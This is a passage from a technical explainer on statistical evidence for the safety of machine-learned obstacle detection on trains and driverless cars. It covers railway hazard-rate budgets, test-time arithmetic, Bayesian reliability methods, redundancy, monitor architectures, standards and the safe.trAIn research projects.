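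The last resort is to stop or hand over to a person. Stopping suits a train better than a car, because signalling keeps other trains away, while a car that stops in a fast lane relies on the drivers behind to notice. A car therefore needs a fallback that includes a route to the hard shoulder, and it must plan that route while its envelope is still small enough for the car to take it.

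## Evidence that an envelope holds

The margins, shields and barriers described so far depend on a claim that some bound fails at no more than a stated rate. A developer has to defend that claim in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. About 30 test cases without a failure can support a failure rate below 1 in 10, but railways set limits of around one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

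### How railways divide a hazard rate

A tolerable hazard rate is the highest rate of dangerous failures per hour that a safety function may have. UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023) defines the main ETCS hazard as a train exceeding the safe speed or distance given to ETCS. The on-board equipment may cause this once in a billion hours, and so may the trackside equipment in the area the train visits. UNISIG divides each allowance between functions and the transmission of messages:

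| Part of ETCS | Dangerous failures allowed per hour |
|---|---|
| On-board functions, including odometry | 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ |
| On-board share of transmission | 0.33 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Trackside share of transmission | 0.33 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Trackside functions | 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ |

The first row covers the train's confidence interval, along with the central computer, the driver's display and other parts. Suppliers have to prove the total for the row. If a supplier allotted a tenth of that total to odometry, the interval could fail dangerously no more than once in 15 billion hours.

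Some failures have looser limits because another safeguard catches them. For example, the on-board equipment is allowed to miss a balise group once in 10 million hours, since ETCS normally tells the train where to expect the next group. All the rates assume a one-hour reference journey, which covers 260 km on a high-speed line or 80 km on a conventional one. On a railway that differs greatly from this reference, the system could miss its target even if the equipment met every requirement.

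Engineers have started to extend this method to satellite positioning. The ERTMS Users Group's draft hazard analysis, *GNSS Augmentation for ERTMS/ETCS* (2022), treats an inadequate bound on a satellite range error as a hazard. It links this hazard to the main ETCS hazard and divides its tolerable rate among on-board, trackside and transmission equipment.

Suppliers also have to divide each rate between random and systematic failures under EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics. Engineers can measure the rates of random failures, such as a chip wearing out. Systematic failures come from mistakes in design or software, and the standard controls them mainly by requiring a rigorous development process, with the strictest requirements at safety integrity level 4. A neural network's errors are systematic because a network that misplaces an object in an image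 will do so every time it receives that image. They look random only because the train keeps meeting new scenes.

### Three billion hours

Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate r. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a tester needs a failure-free period so long that a system with rate r would get through it at most 5% of the time:

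e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, which gives T ≥ 3.0 / r.

For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the required test time T is three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would need 600 years. If one failure occurs during the test, T rises to about 4.7 billion hours. A system that only just meets the target would almost certainly fail the test. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true failure rate would have to be about 1/28 of the target.

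Waymo's analysis of its crash rates, which Fortune reported in November 2026, covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is 13.5 million hours. Even with no dangerous failures, this record would support an upper limit on the dangerous failure rate of only about one in 4.5 million hours, more than 200 times weaker than the ETCS figure.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing alone can never establish the very low failure rates such software requires. Their example was a system allowed to fail once in a billion 10-hour missions. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and the first failure among 10,000 copies tested together would take 114 years on average.

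They also considered extrapolating from the improvement seen as engineers find and fix bugs. They fitted a trend to data from six experimental programs. For one program, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the trend reached the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The quickest of the six would take 45,000 years. Testing faster than real time helps software that receives few inputs. But with one input a minute and tests running 1,000 times faster than real time, finding the last bug would still take between 19 and 66 years. A perception network processes many images a second, so faster testing would help it little, and a simulator may not reproduce the image details that cause its errors.

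### Frames, trips and failures that cluster

A camera that takes ten frames a second records three billion frames in about 83,000 hours, which 17 trains could collect in a year. If no failures occur in that time, the record supports a limit of about one failure in 28,000 hours, however many frames it contains. It does not support a limit of one failure in a billion hours, because each hour contains 36,000 frames.

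Perception errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, so the three billion frames are not independent tests either. Failures can also cluster because one failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make the next more likely, as Salako and Zhao (2022) note in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*.

They use a model in which a share p of all executions fail, and an execution that follows a failure fails with probability q. When p is small, the probability of n executions without a failure is approximately

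e^(−n × p × (1 − q)).

If failures are independent, q equals p and the last factor hardly matters. With q = 0.99, a failure lasts 100 frames on average, and the tester needs 100 times as many frames to support the same claim about p. Showing that fewer than one frame in a billion fails would then take 8.3 million hours of testing instead of 83,000.

An assessor rarely knows q, so Salako and Zhao consider one who only doubts that the executions are independent. In some of their scenarios, this assessor ends up less confident in a system that never fails in testing than in one that fails a few times, because a perfect record could also occur if successes came in very long runs and the tests never reached the conditions that cause failures. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation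 can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

Whole trips can also be related. A thousand summer runs along one line pass the same signals in similar light and include no snow, so they are good evidence about that line in summer but poor evidence about other lines or seasons.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only partial beliefs that the assessor can defend. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, mention that these beliefs could be based on successful use of the software elsewhere,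 detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process. The method then considers every distribution consistent with these beliefs and gives the least favourable result.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to driverless cars. The assessor has a prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and wants to show that it is below a looser limit r. In the worst case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and a system that misses the goal has a rate right at the limit, where testing takes longest to expose it. After T failure-free hours or miles, the odds that the claim is true are at least

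θ / (1 − θ) × e^((r − ε)T).

For 95% confidence that a vehicle's fatality rate is below a limit, the odds that it is must reach 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues used the fatality rate of human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the limit and a rate 100 times lower as the goal. Classical statistics requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million if θ, the prior probability that the vehicle meets the goal, is 90%, but 476 million if θ is 10%.

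The same formula can be applied to a railway limit of one failure in a billion hours, with a goal 100 times lower:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 billion |
| 50% | 3.0 billion |
| 90% | 750 million |
| 94% | 190 million |
| 95% | None |

Nearly all the confidence therefore has to come from prior evidence. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence would still need to test the fleet of 1,000 trains for 150 years. One who starts with 95% needs no test, but that confidence would have to come from evidence that similar systems, developed in a similar way, turned out to fail less than once in 100 billion hours. Railways have long experience with signalling software but no comparable record for neural networks.

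The method is also strict about failures. After 43 fatalities, Zhao and colleagues' version needs 79 billion miles to show that cars are 20% safer than human drivers, while the classical test needs 5 billion. No amount of testing can support a limit below the engineering goal, because the assessor started with no belief about lower rates. Assumptions that are cautious for one claim can be optimistic for another, so the assessor has to work out the worst case again for each claim.

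### When the network changes

Developers retrain perception networks regularly, and a retrained network can make mistakes on images that the old one handled well. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence carries over. If version A has driven the 69 million miles that justify the claim, and the assessor is certain that version B is at least as safe, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million more miles without a fatality, and at 80% it needs 170 million.

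That last figure is higher than the 69 million miles A needed from the start. The calculation for A used a strong prior belief that A met the engineering goal, while the calculation for B uses only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. Beyond a certain point, more good miles by A raise the requirement for B, because the main remaining doubt is then the small chance that B is worse than A.

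*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes a development cycle for driverless regional trains that repeats the verification and safety assessment of the learned functions. Repeating the assessment is necessary, but it does not shorten the statistical work.

### Redundant channels and shared causes

A system can also reach a very low failure rate by combining several channels with moderate ones. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions of a program vote on each output, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the system fails with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹² per input, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one input a second. If the failures are not independent, the rate could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

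Testing the versions separately cannot narrow that range, and testing them together takes too long. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independent pairs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If a shared weakness makes them fail together once in 10 million hours instead, a tester could run the system for 100 years and probably never see it happen. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

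The same arithmetic applies to obstacle detection. Suppose a train has three detection modules that each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and the train fails to react only if all three miss. The table shows how often the train fails to react, depending on the share of each module's misses that come from a cause affecting all three, such as a dark object in dense fog.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Obstacles missed by all three |
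|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |

If a common cause accounted for only one in a million misses, the rate in the first row would double. Adding a fourth module with the same weakness would barely change the last two rows.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, are more optimistic. They assessed a design for slow freight trains with no staff on board. It combines neural networks with conventional image processing in three modules, each with two channels, that feed a voter. Working up from the error rate of a single channel to the complete system, they conclude that high confidence in the detection function is possible despite realistic machine-learning errors. This result assumes that the modules are independent. Separate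 power supplies and housings can make hardware faults independent, but networks trained on similar images may share the same gaps, and fog affects all cameras on a train at once.

Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash suggest that redundancy is still worth having. But a developer can seldom multiply the channels' failure rates and use the product in a safety case without separate evidence about shared causes of failure.

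### A simple monitor around a complex component

Developers can also leave the learned component unproven and rely on a simpler one for safety. In a Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller drives while a monitor checks it, and a verified controller takes over if the monitor detects a problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design because architecture, testing and verification together still don't fully cover situations that nobody anticipated. The road-vehicle version has a "doer" that proposes actions, a "checker" that accepts or rejects them and a fallback that brings the car to a low-risk state.

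If the learned component produces a dangerous output once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 100,000 of these, a dangerous output gets through once in a billion hours. Supporting the first figure takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which is feasible. Supporting the second by testing takes 300,000 dangerous outputs without a miss, and collecting that many in normal service would take three billion hours, the same as before. Engineers can create dangerous outputs artificially, but they must then argue that these resemble real ones.

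A monitor offers an advantage when it is simple enough that engineers can prove it correct instead of counting failures. Checking that a train can stop within the distance known to be clear takes a few lines of code, which engineers can verify with established methods. Zhao and colleagues suggest that evidence about such a subsystem could supply the prior confidence that their calculation needs. However, if the monitor and the controller get the clear distance from the same camera and network, the monitor will miss the same obstacles as the controller.

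Simple monitors also perform worse than the components they supervise. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call this a major bottleneck in *Synergistic Simplex*. Architectures with such monitors normally prohibit them from using the learned component's outputs, but the paper proposes a way to allow this while preserving the formal guarantees.

Developers also have to measure how well the checker works. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how to do this from logged decisions. Engineers can see what happened after the checker allowed an action, but when it intervenes they have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, so the answer depends on the simulation. In the paper's made-up log, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two misses. Even if the decisions were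 independent, two misses would only show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1 in 8,000. Salako and Muhammad also found that logs recording failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

### What the standards cover

Road-vehicle standards now address learned perception, though they give developers a framework for the argument and leave its numbers to them. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper summarises the main ones:

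| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from functions that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera dazzled by the sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety arguments for AI components, adapting the other two standards |
| UL 4600 | A structure for scrutinising the evidence in an autonomous system's safety case |

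A network that fails to detect a pedestrian in fog may contain no fault in the sense of ISO 26262, because the software works as built. ISO 21448 addresses this case and requires design measures, verification, validation and further activities once the vehicles are in use.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the parent safety standard for many industries, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the strictest level, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Older safety standards are also hard to apply to an envelope that changes size while the vehicle drives. Groß and colleagues, who proposed the friction margin described earlier, point out that safety analyses traditionally estimate all failure probabilities during design, not during operation.

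Railways have a safety standard for signalling electronics, EN 50129, but in early 2025 they had none for AI-based perception, according to a presentation by the German research project safe.trAIn (2025). The presentation also listed a lack of established tools and processes, and described the application as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

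### What railway projects have demonstrated

The safe.trAIn project is the most direct attempt to build a safety case for learned obstacle detection on trains. RailTarget's *Siemens and partners launch safe.trAIn research project* gives its planned period as January 2022 to December 2024, with a budget of about €23 million and 17 partners led by Siemens. The project used machine learning to detect obstacles, which a human driver does today. It focused on a regional train on open track, where the task is much harder than in a closed metro tunnel because people and animals can reach the rails.

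DIN's *safe train*, from the German standards body, reports that the project partners developed a concept for a fully automated system and validated it in a virtual test field. The final report by VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, adds a safety architecture, a concept for the safety case and two published specifications, one on terminology and one on describing operating conditions. These results do not include approval for passenger service or a measured failure rate on a working line.

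The project's safety argument mainly addresses the known weaknesses of machine learning. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) proposes that developers list these weaknesses and show systematically that each one is absent from their system, and it applies this method to the driverless regional train. The method can reveal that the data lack some kind of weather, or that the network is sensitive to small changes in the image. It gives an assessor reasons to trust the system, but turning those reasons into a number such as θ remains a matter of judgement. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025), Zeller and Schnitzer of Siemens describe the central difficulty as connecting AI techniques to railways' existing approval processes.

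Other projects give the learned part a smaller role. According to AIoD's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023), the SAFEXPLAIN project planned to test an architecture in which deep learning works alongside safety-related software to detect people and obstacles on the track and near the doors. The RemODtrAIn project, which builds on safe.trAIn, develops remote control for trains in depots and uses AI obstacle detection as a support system. Its test vehicles are a high-speed ICE 4 in a Cologne depot and a regional train in Saxony, according to Railways Africa's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025). With a person in control, a missed obstacle does not lead directly to a collision, so even a modest detection rate can be useful.

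### Whether statistical margins belong in a safety case

Gleirscher and colleagues hold that statistical evidence about learned perception can support a railway safety case. Zhao and colleagues support a limited version of this view. If a vehicle in a restricted area, such as a farm, is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, their method needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles when the prior evidence is strong, a distance any developer can drive.

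Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Andéol and colleagues, who study railway signals, share this doubt about conformal prediction on its own. They suggest that covering most of a signal may be enough in practice, which would make lower failure rates easier to reach. They also note that the assumption of exchangeable data will need adapting for systems that run for years.

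The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different target rates in mind. The ETCS figure does not apply directly to obstacle detection, which is not an ETCS function, and published analyses partly disagree on how reliable obstacle detection must be. If a train encounters an obstacle on its track once in 10,000 hours, a limit of one undetected obstacle in 10 million hours would allow it to miss 1 in 1,000. Conformal methods can work at that level with about a thousand independent labelled obstacles, although a stable threshold would take many more. A limit of one in a billion hours would allow the train to miss only 1 in 100,000 and would require at least 100,000 obstacles. A train would need a billion hours of service to meet that many, so developers would have to stage nearly all of them and then justify the claim that staged obstacles resemble the ones a train will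 meet.
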